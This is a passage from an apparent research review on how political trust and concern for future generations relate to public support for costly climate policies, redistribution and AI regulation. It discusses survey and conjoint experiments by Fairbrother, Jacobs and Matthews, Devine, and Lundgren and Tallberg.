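Naming a cost made little or no difference to support for some policies, including a ban on fossil-fuel cars, new nuclear power stations and a requirement that farmers set land aside. Fairbrother and colleagues suggest that people disliked the car ban for other reasons, such as inconvenience, and expected farmers rather than shoppers to pay for the set-aside. People might likewise expect AI labs to absorb the cost of a permit, in which case they would not take a vague mention of cost to mean higher bills for themselves.

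Fossil fuel taxes look expensive even when their cost isn't mentioned, so Fairbrother and colleagues did the opposite and offered versions in which cuts elsewhere would compensate for the tax. These versions were more popular, and the gap in support between trusting and distrustful people was smaller.

In Uppsala University's press release about the study, *Trust more important than cost in climate policy*, Fairbrother says that people with low trust are more likely to overestimate what climate policies cost. This is an interpretation, because the experiment did not ask respondents to estimate costs. It fits the results for regulations less well than those for taxes, which distrustful people opposed more strongly even without a reminder of the cost. If distrustful people already assumed that an efficiency standard would be expensive, a reminder should not have changed their minds. More likely,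 most people overlook the cost of a regulation, and when they notice it, trusting people are more confident that the benefit will be worth it.

The experiment has two other weaknesses. The wordings did not state comparable amounts of money, so the experiment cannot show how large a cost has to be before trust matters. And when Fairbrother and colleagues replaced the scale with each of its nine questions in turn, only six reproduced the main pattern. The other three asked whether politicians are corrupt, serve themselves and take donations that change their priorities. People may care more about whether politicians are competent and keep their promises than about their motives. But those three questions were also the only ones on which a high score meant distrust, so some respondents may have misread them.

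### Trusting a government that opposes the policy

In Poland, trusting people supported some climate policies less than distrustful people did. The European Union was pressing the nationalist government of the time to adopt such policies, and members of the government spoke out against that pressure. Fairbrother and colleagues think that Poles who trusted the government followed its lead. In the other three countries, political leaders generally spoke in favour of cutting emissions.

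On this account, trust makes people more willing to accept the government's judgement, whatever it is. Responses to a proposal to open protected nature areas to more economic activity also support this account. It was the only policy in the survey that would have weakened environmental protection, yet trusting people were more favourable to it than distrustful people. A general sympathy for green policies cannot explain that difference.

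Yet mentioning a cost reduced support more among distrustful Poles than among trusting ones. The government's position seems to affect how much trusting people like a policy before they hear its cost, while trust affects how much people mind paying for it. If a government opposes binding limits on AI, trust in that government could lower support for those limits.

### Waiting for the benefit

A person who refuses to pay now for a benefit in forty years may be impatient, or may doubt that the benefit will ever come. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) presents an experiment designed to separate these motives. *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008) describes an early version with 1,067 American respondents.

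Respondents read a short brief about Social Security, the American public pension programme. It warned that the programme would run short of money, leading to tax increases and benefit cuts of $300 a year each. It said that a much smaller tax increase and benefit cut now would build up savings and prevent this. Depending on the version, the shortage would begin in 5, 10 or 40 years.

Support for the reform, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10 lower when the shortage was 40 years away than when it was 5 years away. The true effect of a 40-year delay may be larger, because Jacobs and Matthews later asked people who had read "40 years" when the trouble would start, and their median answer was 20 years.

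Respondents who trusted the government to use money wisely supported the reform equally whether its benefit was near or distant, while distrustful respondents supported it considerably less when the benefit was distant. Jacobs and Matthews add in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013) that the delay mattered less to people who had read that the reform would be easy to carry out. They found little evidence that impatience explained the effect of the delay.

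The same benefit is a worse return on the money if it arrives 35 years later, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. Trusting people had the same reason to prefer the earlier date, yet the date did not affect their support. They also don't seem to have skimmed the brief and missed the date, since Jacobs and Matthews found that trust made no significant difference to how long people spent reading or to when they thought the shortage would begin.

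Trust and timing mattered most when the survey prompted people to think about the reform's short-term cost to them. This matches the European result, although the policy was a pension reform and the promise concerned a delay. The Social Security reform would have created savings that a later government could spend on something else. An AI permit system creates no such fund, but a later government could repeal it or stop enforcing it.

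### Changing who delivers the policy

*Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) reports later experiments on how institutions affect whether people believe the promises behind a policy. *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015) summarises the results. In one experiment, Americans considered raising the petrol tax by a few cents a gallon to repair roads and bridges. Some read that Congress would oversee the work, while others read that it would be local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers, a military agency that builds public works. Support was a third higher when local governments or the Corps, which were more trusted, were in charge, because people were more confident that they would keep their promise.

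Conservatives reacted most, and their support for the tax doubled when local governments replaced Congress. The tax and the roads stayed the same, so this is hard to reconcile with the idea that conservatives oppose such taxes only on principle. But some conservatives may prefer local government on principle, so their values as well as their trust could explain the increase.

Jacobs and Matthews also tested rules meant to make spending promises more believable. Support rose when the law would place the revenue in a trust fund, a separate account for a single purpose. Handing budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to raise support. A trust fund limits what anyone can do with the money, whereas the public still has to rely on the judgement of independent officials. Making an AI regulator independent may therefore not be enough to win over distrustful people, although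 they might react differently to a regulator that inspects models than to a body that spends taxes.

### Conjoint experiments that found little difference

In *Political Trust and Climate Policy Choice*, Devine, Stoker and Jennings (2023) expected to confirm the heuristic theory but did not. In October and November 2021, they showed 1,558 Germans pairs of proposals for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and asked which they would rather see carried out. Each person made four choices and could not answer "neither" or "don't know". They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses in advance.

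Respondents said how often people could trust "the government in Berlin to do what is right". The high-trust group, about 30% of the sample, answered "most of the time" or "just about always". The table shows which features varied between proposals, the marginal means for the whole sample, and where the two trust groups clearly differed.

| Feature | Versions | Marginal means, all respondents | High trust against low trust |
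|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Wind and solar farms; planting tropical trees; plant-based diets; higher prices for carbon-intensive goods | 0.55 for wind and solar, 0.44 for higher prices | Higher prices: 0.48 against 0.43 |
| Timing of costs | Higher costs in 10, 20 or 30 years | 0.52 for earlier costs, 0.47 for later ones | No clear difference |
| Tax | A tax for the environment; the same with other taxes cut; a tax on polluting goods | 0.55 with other taxes cut, 0.47 for the others | No clear difference |
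| Complexity | Not very, fairly or very complex, according to experts | 0.52 for not very complex, 0.48 for very complex | No clear difference |
| Effect on GDP | Costs 1%; costs 1% and more for future generations; costs 1% but saves on public health; costs 2%; adds 1% | 0.52 with health savings, the rest close to 0.5 | More for future generations: 0.45 against 0.50 |
| Author | Expert panel; government with opposition support; government without it; random members of the public | 0.53 for experts, 0.47 for government without opposition support | No clear difference |
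| Public support | 30%, 45% or 60% in favour | 0.54 for the most popular, 0.45 for the least | No clear difference |

Devine and colleagues rejected eight of their ten hypotheses. Distrustful people were no more put off than trusting people by complexity, public opposition or a doubling of the cost to GDP. They also did not prefer proposals from ordinary citizens to proposals from the government, which weakens the case for using citizens' assemblies to win them over.

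Trusting and distrustful people both disliked higher prices, but distrustful people disliked them more, as the theory predicts. Trusting people were less willing to pass costs on to future generations, whereas distrustful people were indifferent. If trust simply made people tolerate any cost, trusting people should have accepted this one more readily. They may have objected because they also tend to care more about future generations, as the correlations in the earlier four-country survey suggest.

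A Finnish conjoint experiment had a similar result for delay. In 2019, 830 people each made seven choices between policies on subjects such as health, education and the environment. A benefit that arrived in 5 to 10 years was as popular as one that arrived within two. A wait of 20 to 30 years lowered a policy's chance of being chosen by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 19 points for a large tax increase. Trust did not significantly change the effect of delay.

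The Finnish result is too imprecise to be strong evidence against Jacobs and Matthews. Only 87 respondents were in the high-trust group. The published estimate and its p-value imply that high trust could have made the penalty for delay anywhere from about 6 points larger to 9 points smaller. That range includes the possibility that trusting people did not mind the delay at all.

### What a forced choice leaves out

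In the illustrative model, a choice between two proposals can hide the effect of trust. With the same values as before for H, q and w, the expected benefit of a policy is 500 times p, where p is a person's confidence that the government will make it work. Suppose one proposal costs 200 and another 300. A trusting person with p at 0.7 expects a benefit of 350 and supports both. A distrustful person with p at 0.3 expects a benefit of 150 and opposes both. Asked to choose between the proposals, both people pick the cheaper one, so the experiment records the same answer from two people who would vote differently on either proposal alone.

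Devine and colleagues likewise suggest that people want similar climate policies if there is going to be a policy, but may disagree about whether there should be one. The method fixes the average marginal mean at 0.5 in both the distrustful and the trusting group, so the experiment could not have shown that distrustful people support climate policy less.

This does not explain everything, however. If a higher cost bothered distrustful people more, as Fairbrother and colleagues found, distrustful people should have picked the cheaper proposal more consistently than trusting people did, and a forced choice can detect that difference.

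Part of the explanation may be that respondents saw little difference in cost between the German proposals. Every proposal involved a tax and higher costs later. Respondents as a whole reacted almost the same way to a policy that cost 2% of GDP as to one that added 1%, so there was little reaction for trust to change. Devine and colleagues concede that many people may not think of GDP as a cost. Distrustful people did react more strongly to the most concrete cost in the table, higher prices for things like electricity and plastic.

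The result for the tax feature is harder to dismiss. People preferred a new tax by 8 percentage points if other taxes would fall, so they had understood the feature. Distrustful people valued the tax cuts slightly more than trusting people did, as the theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Choices and ratings from the same people

Kantorowicz, Collewet and colleagues (2023), in *How to finance green investments?*, collected both forced choices and ratings, so their results can show what forcing a choice changes. In October 2022, 1,589 Italians and 1,576 Dutch people compared eight pairs of green investment packages. The packages differed in size, in which other countries would make similar investments, and in whether the money came from debt, one of four taxes or cuts in other spending. Respondents chose one package from each pair, then rated both from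 1 to 7. Kantorowicz and colleagues counted a rating of 5 or more as support.

Only about 40% of the ratings showed support. The choices alone would not have shown this, because respondents had to choose one package even if they disliked both.

However, forcing a choice can also bring out differences in priorities that ratings miss. When choosing between packages, people with more concern for future generations were less attracted to paying with debt. This difference disappeared in the ratings, but largely returned when Kantorowicz and colleagues kept only the pairs in which a respondent supported one package and not the other. The experiment did not compare people by political trust, so it cannot show whether differences by trust would follow the same pattern.

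The findings on debt also bear on John Broome's proposal that the present generation cut emissions and have its descendants pay for it. Debt was more popular than income tax or VAT, by 5 to 13 percentage points in the choices. But it appealed less to people who care about future generations, who might otherwise be natural supporters of climate policy. They had some reason to be reluctant, since about 40% of respondents in each country said that future generations would bear most of the burden of public debt. Impatience again explained little, as people who preferred a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later were no keener on debt than anyone else.

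Support for taxes on carbon and on wealth was higher still, at about 20 percentage points above support for income tax. This seems to contradict the dislike of fossil fuel taxes that Fairbrother and colleagues found. One reason may be that the revenue would pay for green investment. Many people may also have supported the carbon tax because they did not expect to pay it themselves, just as efficiency standards can be popular because people do not notice their cost. Respondents who thought that poorer households would bear much of the carbon tax were much less supportive.

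### Other reasons for the conflict

Devine and colleagues suggest that a conjoint table, with seven facts about each proposal, gives people enough information to do without the shortcut.

The amount of information cannot be the whole answer, because trust still made a difference when Jacobs and Matthews gave respondents a detailed brief and a summary that stayed on the screen. The content of the information may matter more. The Finnish tables stated how likely each policy was to achieve its aims, which people would otherwise use trust to guess. The German tables instead described complexity and public support, and respondents had to infer from these whether the government would succeed.

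The German experiment also varied who had proposed a policy, but not who would carry it out. Germans who distrust their government might welcome a plan from an expert panel and still expect the government to carry it out badly. Jacobs and Matthews varied which body would carry out a policy, and support changed with it. Support also depended on the institution in the Finnish experiment, where policies decided by the European Union, which Finns trust less than their own parliament, were 5.7 percentage points less popular than policies decided within Finland.

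National differences are a weak explanation. Devine and colleagues studied only Germany, which was also one of the four countries Fairbrother and colleagues studied. The polling firm YouGov ran both surveys in the same year.

The measure of trust is a better candidate explanation. Devine and colleagues asked one question and split the answers into two groups, 30 to 70. If trust follows a bell curve, that split weakens its correlation with anything else by about a quarter, and the lower reliability of a single question weakens it further. Still, Fairbrother and colleagues also split their sample in two, at the median, and the costly versions of almost all policies still lost more support in the distrustful half. Timing may have added to the problem in Germany, which held an election in September 2021 but didn't have a new government until December. "The government in Berlin" could therefore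 have meant ministers who were about to leave.

The German estimates are also too imprecise to show that the trust groups do not differ. For one level of complexity, Devine and colleagues report a difference between the groups of 2.8 percentage points (p = 0.20), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.5 to 7 points. Complexity changed the choices of the whole sample by only about 4 points, so the data cannot rule out that trust matters a good deal to how people respond to complexity.

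On balance, the rating experiments better show whether trust affects acceptance of a costly policy, because people could reject it. Trust seems to matter much less when people choose between versions of a policy, which the conjoint experiments are more informative about. A government may therefore gain little by designing a special version of a costly rule to win over distrustful people. In Germany, cuts to other taxes and broad public backing made a proposal more attractive to trusting and distrustful people alike. A researcher could test this interpretation by showing people the same conjoint tables, then asking whether they would prefer their chosen proposal to no policy.

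## Experiments that try to change trust or concern for the future

The climate experiments randomly varied the policy but not respondents' trust in government. They compared respondents who already trusted the government with those who did not, and these groups also differ in other ways, such as upbringing, income and temperament. Any of these differences might produce both trust and support for climate policy. The same problem applies to concern for future generations. To learn whether either attitude causes support, researchers have to change it in a randomly chosen group and see whether support changes.

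Experiments that changed trust in government have had almost no effect on support for taxes and public spending. Experiments that made people think about future generations have slightly raised support for climate policy. This contrast is limited evidence that values matter more than trust, because the trust experiments dealt with redistribution (taxing some people to help others) and the other experiments seldom showed that participants' values had changed.

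### Corruption stories and trust

American income inequality has grown for decades without making redistribution more popular. One established explanation, which Hetherington's work supports, is that Americans distrust the government that would carry it out. Peyton's *Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?* (2020) tested this with three survey experiments that used information about political corruption to change people's trust. Trust rose by a large amount, but support for redistribution hardly moved, and the estimates were about the same as in two placebo experiments.

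Researchers can use the instrumental-variable method to estimate the effect of trust from the effect of a text. If a text raises trust by 0.5 standard deviations and support by 0.02, then one standard deviation of trust adds 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 standard deviations of support. This calculation is valid only if the text is assigned at random, changes trust, does not raise some people's trust while lowering other people's, and affects support only through trust. Researchers can randomise who reads the text and measure the change in trust, but they cannot prove that the text affected support only through trust.

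Information about corruption probably affects more than trust. People who learn that officials are honest may trust the government more, but they may also conclude that the rich earned their money fairly. Greater trust should raise support for redistribution and the belief about the rich should lower it, so a real effect of trust could go unnoticed.

In *Perceptions of Corruption and Preferences for Redistributive Policies*, Busso, Messina and Quigua (2026) found signs of this second influence. In 2021 they surveyed 21,471 people in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Guatemala, Mexico, Panama and Peru. One group read about the Odebrecht scandal, in which politicians and officials took bribes for public contracts, and learned that bribes and inflated budgets cost the region 2.6% of its GDP. Another group read about the Panama Papers, leaked documents that revealed how rich people and companies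 hid money offshore. A control group read nothing.

Both texts made people more likely to call the distribution of income unfair. They also raised support for taxing rich households more heavily than middle-class ones, by about 0.05 standard deviations. But they did not change support for higher corporate taxes, a broader income tax, a higher VAT, or larger pensions and cash transfers paid for by taxes. The experiment was large enough to detect effects of about 0.05 standard deviations on these questions.

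The corruption text reduced people's belief that public officials and firms consider the interests of people like them. It did not significantly change their opinion of politicians, perhaps because that opinion could hardly get worse. The average answer on whether politicians commonly take bribes was 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 4. Busso and colleagues suggest that distrust kept people's anger about inequality from increasing their support for broader redistribution. That is plausible, but the results would look the same if anger and distrust each had almost no effect on support.

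Experiments that tell people about corruption may also be changing the wrong part of trust. In the European experiment that named the costs of climate policies, distrust was linked to reactions to cost, but answers to the questions about corruption and self-interest did not show the same link. Unless respondents misread those questions, a story about corruption could change trust a lot without affecting the judgement that matters for a costly policy. Latin Americans who read about Odebrecht were more likely to agree that the state has the capacity to reduce inequality.

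Distrust of business seems to have clearer effects. *Meet the Oligarchs* (Di Tella, Dubra and Lagomarsino, 2016) reports an online experiment in which respondents who were given a negative view of business leaders then wanted higher taxes and fewer meetings between government and the private sector. Like the Latin American support for taxing the rich, this fits the argument of Aghion and colleagues that people turn to the state when they distrust companies. For AI, it suggests that it may be easier to show that trust in labs affects support for regulation than to show that trust in government does.

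### British experiments and a Swiss panel

*Political trust and redistribution preferences* (Devine, 2024) reports four preregistered experiments on nearly 7,000 people in Britain between 2020 and 2022. Devine also worked on the German conjoint experiment. Respondents read a text of 130 to 170 words in which an anonymous scientist described working with the government. The favourable version praised the government's competence and good intentions as well as its integrity, and the unfavourable version reversed the wording. A control group read about working in a bookshop. Respondents then said how often they could trust the government and whether spending on pensions, the National Health Service (NHS) and unemployment benefits should rise, fall or stay the same.

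On average, reading a text changed trust by about a third of the gap in trust between Labour and Conservative voters. Trust differed between readers of the favourable and unfavourable versions by about 90% of that gap. But views on spending did not change significantly, and any change was at most a tenth of the gap in those views between the two parties' voters.

Two of the experiments tested Rudolph and Evans's claim that trust matters when people have to sacrifice something. Half the respondents were asked whether they would still want more spending if it meant higher taxes. The texts had no more effect on their answers than on the other respondents' answers. The other two experiments included a version that praised politicians' handling of public money in the same three areas. This version should have made trust especially relevant, but it barely raised trust, so the test was weak.

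A rough calculation suggests that the British samples were large enough to find an effect of the size that climate surveys imply. In the four-country survey, one standard deviation of trust went with 0.71 points more support on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose that this link is entirely causal, that the standard deviation of support is 2.5 points, and that a text raises trust by 0.3 standard deviations. Support would then rise by

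0.3 × 0.71 ≈ 0.21 points, or about 0.085 standard deviations.

An experiment would need about 2,200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, slightly more than Devine probably had for each main text. Comparing the favourable text with the unfavourable one doubles the expected effect, so about 550 people per group would be enough. Devine found no effect in that comparison either.

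The effects of trust might take longer to appear than a survey lasts. Devine therefore also used the Swiss Household Panel, in which the same people answered questions about trust and redistribution repeatedly between 1999 and 2018. It covers about 12,600 people and 65,000 yearly interviews. Devine separated differences between people from changes within each person. For example, upbringing and other fixed traits could explain why Anna's trust in the federal government averages 7 out of 10 and Beat's averages 4, but not why Anna's rises from 6 to 8.

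When a person's trust changed, their views on social spending and on taxing high incomes hardly changed. Trust from earlier years made no difference either. Random variation in answers to a single trust question would make a real effect look smaller, but the estimate for taxes on high incomes was precisely zero. However, higher trust went with more support for redistribution among right-wing respondents and less among left-wing ones. Rudolph and Evans's theory predicts the result for right-wing respondents, which an average across everyone would hide.

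People with higher average trust did support more social spending, as earlier surveys had found. Devine suggests that people may form both attitudes by early adulthood, or that a stable trait such as personality shapes both. In either case, trust would correlate with support without causing it. Trust could still help predict who will back a policy, but a government could not increase support by improving its reputation.

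A few studies had different results. Kuziemko and colleagues (2015) asked Americans to respond to negative statements about the government and showed them a graph about its lack of transparency. This slightly lowered support for transfers to the poor. Colombo and Ray (2024) found that changes in Italians' trust in other people affected their support for generous welfare. Devine notes that trust in other people may work differently from trust in government.

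### From redistribution to future risks

These results are a problem for the trust explanation of climate attitudes, because redistribution was one of the theory's original successes. Surveys had linked trust to support for redistribution as convincingly as they now link it to support for climate policy, but randomized experiments did not confirm the link. Pensions also resemble climate policy in that most respondents would pay now and benefit much later.

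But redistribution is a familiar subject, and many people formed a view on it long ago. Someone who has used the NHS for forty years has little need to use trust as a shortcut to an opinion, whereas nobody has experience of a department that licenses AI models. The wording may also matter, because the British question asked about uses of taxpayers' money without mentioning the government. Devine accepts that people may draw on their trust only when a question names the body they would have to rely on.

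Trust is also much more strongly correlated with support for climate policy than with Swiss support for social spending. In the four-country survey, a difference of one standard deviation in trust went with a difference in climate policy support of 7% of the whole scale. In Switzerland, the most trusting people scored only 0.1 points higher than the least trusting on a three-point scale of support for social spending. If trust has little to do with Swiss views on redistribution, changing trust would probably not affect those views much.

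A short text may not change the right kind of trust. Trust in government combines a judgement of its recent performance with a more settled feeling about the political system. Devine deliberately chose a survey question to which people's answers change easily. A scientist's story might change that answer for a few minutes without changing the settled feeling. The Swiss panel partly answers this objection, because its respondents changed their minds in response to real events. Defenders of the theory could reply that settled trust hardly changes even over 19 years. If so, building trust would be of little use to a government that wants support for a costly AI rule soon.

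A government can change which body people have to trust more easily than it can change their general trust in government. When Jacobs and Matthews put a more trusted body in charge of road repairs, support for the tax rose although general trust in government had not changed. Their result is compatible with Devine's if people judge a policy by the body that runs it and pay little attention to the government's overall reputation.

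Trust could also lower the demand for new policy. Devine suggests that trusting people may assume current arrangements are satisfactory. With AI, they might think a competent government already has the labs under control. If so, a text that raised trust would make a new law seem both more workable and less necessary.

### Making people think about future generations

*Big Dilemmas, Little Time* (2026) reports an experiment on concern for the future with 22,370 people in ten advanced economies. Emphasising that climate change will burden younger generations disproportionately made people more willing to accept economic sacrifices now for climate benefits later. An exploratory analysis found a larger effect at higher incomes, which makes sense if richer people can more easily afford the sacrifice.

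With so many respondents, even a small effect can be statistically significant. In two equal groups of this total size, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations would be significant. The treatment may also have worked without changing anyone's values. People who learn that the young will suffer more than expected have a new reason to act, even if they care about the young no more than before. In the illustrative model, the information raises H, the size of the harm, and need not change w, the weight on future people. Corruption stories pose the same difficulty, because they change beliefs about fairness as well as trust.

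Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, partly avoided the difficulty by leaving climate change out of the treatment. They surveyed 1,615 Swedish adults. Before giving their views on climate policy, half stated how many children they had or planned to have, saw an estimate of how many descendants they would have over the next 250 years, and divided an imaginary stock of resources between people living today and people living in 2100, 2300 and 2500. The other half did these tasks afterwards.

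The four policies would cut emissions from flights, food, fuel and clothing by making them more expensive. Respondents saw a personal cost based on their own spending and a randomly chosen low, medium or high price increase. People who had first thought about their descendants supported the policies more, by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale (0.15 standard deviations). This difference appeared at all three cost levels, though it was not statistically significant for the aviation policy alone.

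This is better evidence about costly policies than the question about taxes in Britain, because each respondent saw a price that applied to them. It is less clear what the task changed in people. The control group divided the resources after considering climate policies, which might have influenced their choices, so Agneman and colleagues could not test whether the treatment increased altruism. The treatment had an effect among women and non-binary people but not among men, though the difference between the groups was only borderline significant.

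Psychologists have tried to increase concern for future generations by appealing to people's wish to leave a good legacy. Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) asked people to write about how they wanted future generations to remember them. This increased their intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways and their donations to an environmental charity. Wickersham, Zaval and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of place and legacy framing on climate action*, repeated the experiment with 988 Americans aged 18 to 87. One group wrote about their legacy, another about a place they loved and how climate change might affect it, and a control group about how to make scrambled eggs.

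The legacy exercise raised a measure of how much people care about their legacy by about 0.5 standard deviations, according to the published test statistics. Environmental intentions rose by about 0.4 standard deviations. Donations rose by about 0.17, with people promising about 50 cents more of a $10 prize they might win. Older people cared more about their legacy than young adults did, but the exercise worked equally well at all ages.

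The replication is encouraging but not fully independent, because Zaval worked on both studies. The legacy exercise asked people how they would benefit the environment or other people after their death, which may have hinted at the answers the researchers wanted. Writing about a beloved place also raised legacy motivation, so the effect was not specific to that exercise.

Wickersham and colleagues did not measure policy support, and donations are a poor substitute because the climate video shown by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues raised donations but had little effect on policy support. Hironuma and Kobayashi (2026) likewise found that people who endorse moral principles about future generations do not automatically accept concrete policies that follow from those principles.

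*When money is not enough* (Testori, 2026) describes two preregistered experiments in which more than 2,000 participants played economic games that involved taking from a shared resource. Groups were more likely to use the resource sustainably when they knew that their decisions would affect a future generation. Moderate financial incentives did not achieve this alone, but they strengthened the effect of knowing about the future generation. In such a game, however, restraint directly leaves more for the next players, whereas supporters of a climate tax have to rely on a government to turn their sacrifice into a benefit.

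Campaigners report much larger effects when they leave out the cost. *Later Is Too Late*, a report by the Potential Energy Coalition and partner organisations, presents message tests from 23 countries. A text about protecting future generations raised strong support for government climate action by an average of 11 percentage points, and one about making polluters accountable raised it by 7. These figures measure support for action in general, so they are weak evidence of whether people would accept higher prices.

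### How far attitudes moved, and whether support followed

A fair comparison requires measuring how much each experiment changed both the attitude it targeted and support for a policy.

| Experiment | Change in trust or concern | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| Peyton, United States | Large rise in trust | Close to zero for redistribution |
| Devine, Britain | Favourable and unfavourable texts differed by about 90% of the Labour–Conservative gap in trust | No significant change in views on spending, with or without higher taxes |
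| Busso and colleagues, corruption text | Less trust in officials and firms, no significant change for politicians | Slight rise for taxing the rich, none for broader taxes or transfers |
| Agneman and colleagues, Sweden | Could not be tested | Up 0.15 standard deviations for costly climate policies |
| Wickersham and colleagues, United States | Legacy motivation up about 0.5 standard deviations | Measured donations instead, up about 0.17 standard deviations |

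The trust experiments changed trust but not support. In Sweden, support rose, but greater concern for the future may not be the reason. In the four-country survey, each additional standard deviation of concern was associated with 0.45 points more support for climate policies. If that figure measured the causal effect of concern, the Swedish task would have had to raise concern by about 0.9 standard deviations (0.4 / 0.45) to produce its 0.4-point increase in support. That is almost twice as much as several minutes of writing about one's legacy raised legacy motivation.

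The survey may have understated the influence of concern by measuring it badly. More probably, the task also affected support in other ways. Agneman and colleagues found that the task made people worry more about the climate effects of other people's flights and clothing. Why the task raised support for a costly policy hardly matters to a campaigner, but it matters a great deal to the dispute between trust and values, because worrying about harm is different from caring more about the people who will suffer it.

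The studies also asked about different policies. Trust did not change opinions on pensions and benefits, while thinking about descendants changed opinions on fuel and food prices. Researchers could remove this difference by randomly giving people either the scientist's story or the descendants task before the same Swedish policy questions. A random part of each group could answer questions about trust and concern for the future instead. This would show how much the story changed trust and the task changed concern, without those questions affecting anyone's answers on policy.

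## Surveys of who supports AI rules and whom they trust to make them

Surveys find broad support for AI regulation but conflict on whether that support is related to trust in government. In the largest survey, which covered seven countries, trust made no clear difference to whether people thought AI needs regulating. In a smaller American survey about slowing AI down or banning some of it, people who trusted the government were more supportive than people who trusted it less but had the same trust in AI companies and the technology. None of these surveys measured how much people care about future generations, so they can test the trust explanation but cannot compare it with values.

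### The seven-country survey

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.28, and every country's average was above the midpoint of 4.

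A regression then compared people within the same country. Those who saw AI as more of a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as more of an opportunity. People who correctly answered three factual questions about AI scored 0.26 points higher than the rest, although this may partly reflect who was reading carefully. Support was also about 0.6 points higher among people over 65 than among the young, among people with high incomes than among the poor, and among people with degrees than among those with little education.

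Trust and ideology mattered much less. People with high confidence in their government scored 0.12 points higher than people with low confidence, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.28. The difference for confidence in technology companies was 0.13 points and equally uncertain. People on the left and right were both within 0.1 points of people in the centre. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that people judge AI regulation by what they expect the technology to do. They cite Ehret's *Public preferences for governing AI technology* (2022) as earlier evidence for this from several countries.

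The result for perceived risk is less consistent than that conclusion suggests, because people who called AI neither an opportunity nor a risk supported regulation less than those who called it an opportunity. Many of them probably just chose the middle of both scales. This middle group fell much further behind when Lundgren and Tallberg counted only answers of 5 or more as support, which meant that "neither agree nor disagree" counted as no support.

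### What people want the rules to do

The same respondents took part in a conjoint experiment. Each saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare, chose one from each pair and rated both. The proposals differed in whether they would strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

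Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose about 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps in favour of government and of international rules were about 3 points each. The table shows how many percentage points more often people in each country chose the first option than the second.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
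|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |

Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, including those for safety in China and India and for government in India and South Africa. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth, and that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to rules written by companies because their states are less well equipped to govern complex technology. The second suggestion resembles the trust-as-heuristic theory, because in both people favour whichever institution they expect to govern capably. People preferred international rules in every country surveyed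 except the two leading AI powers.

Preferences also varied with what AI was used for. For AI in the workplace, respondents did not clearly prefer government to firms. Their preference for international rules was strongest, at 5 points, for AI in warfare, where one country's weapons threaten another.

Respondents' ratings, which can show dislike that a forced choice hides, showed little of it. Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that even the least popular combination, national rules written by technology firms to promote innovation, averaged about 4.5 out of 7. No proposal mentioned a cost, so respondents had little reason to reject any of them.

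Trust did affect one of the choices. People with high confidence in their government preferred rules from government more strongly than those with low confidence did. People with high confidence in technology companies preferred government less strongly, though they still leaned slightly towards it. Lundgren and Tallberg, who had not planned these comparisons in advance, suggest that trust affects whom people want to regulate AI even if it has no clear effect on whether they want regulation at all.

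### How much the result on trust can prove

The seven-country survey's question about regulation was a poor test of the trust explanation, though the results seem to count against it. In the heuristic theory, trust matters mainly when a policy requires a sacrifice, and agreeing that "AI requires regulation" involves no sacrifice. The theory therefore predicts roughly what Lundgren and Tallberg found.

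The question also doesn't specify who would regulate AI. Later in the questionnaire, the introduction to the experiment described self-regulation by technology firms as one way to regulate AI. Someone who distrusts the government could agree that AI requires regulation and have the companies in mind. This might explain a result that runs against the illustrative model, which predicts that people with more confidence in technology companies are less likely to support regulation. In the second version of the regression, which counted answers of 5 or more as support, people with high confidence in the companies had about 30% higher odds of supporting regulation than people with low confidence, a statistically significant difference.

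Across the seven countries together, people disagreed a good deal about whether AI requires regulation, which leaves differences that trust might explain. The standard deviation of the answers was 1.63 on a scale that spans six points, and age, education and income all helped to predict who agreed. In China, however, nearly everyone agreed, and the standard deviation was only 1.0.

Some of that variation is noise. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, including more than half of those in India, where answers varied most. But South Africans passed more often than anyone else and their answers varied almost as much, so inattention can't explain all of the variation. Survey weights also make the results less precise. Few people with little schooling joined the online panels in India, South Africa and the UK, so each of those who did could count for as many as 16 or 17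 people. By a standard approximation, the 14,239 weighted interviews are only as precise as about 4,400 unweighted ones.

Even so, the estimate is precise enough to rule something out. Suppose that the high-trust and low-trust groups are two standard deviations apart, as they would be if answers were spread evenly over the seven points. The difference of 0.12 points then amounts to

0.12 / 1.63 / 2 ≈ 0.04 standard deviations of support for each standard deviation of trust,

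and the top of the confidence interval to about 0.09. The corresponding figure in the four-country climate survey is roughly 0.28, if the standard deviation of support was 2.5 points. Trust is therefore much less closely tied to the opinion that AI requires regulation than to support for climate policies with acknowledged costs.

That opinion correlated only weakly with trust in government (0.06) and with perceived risk (0.11), sharing about 1% of its variation with the latter. People can think of AI as a great opportunity and still want it regulated.

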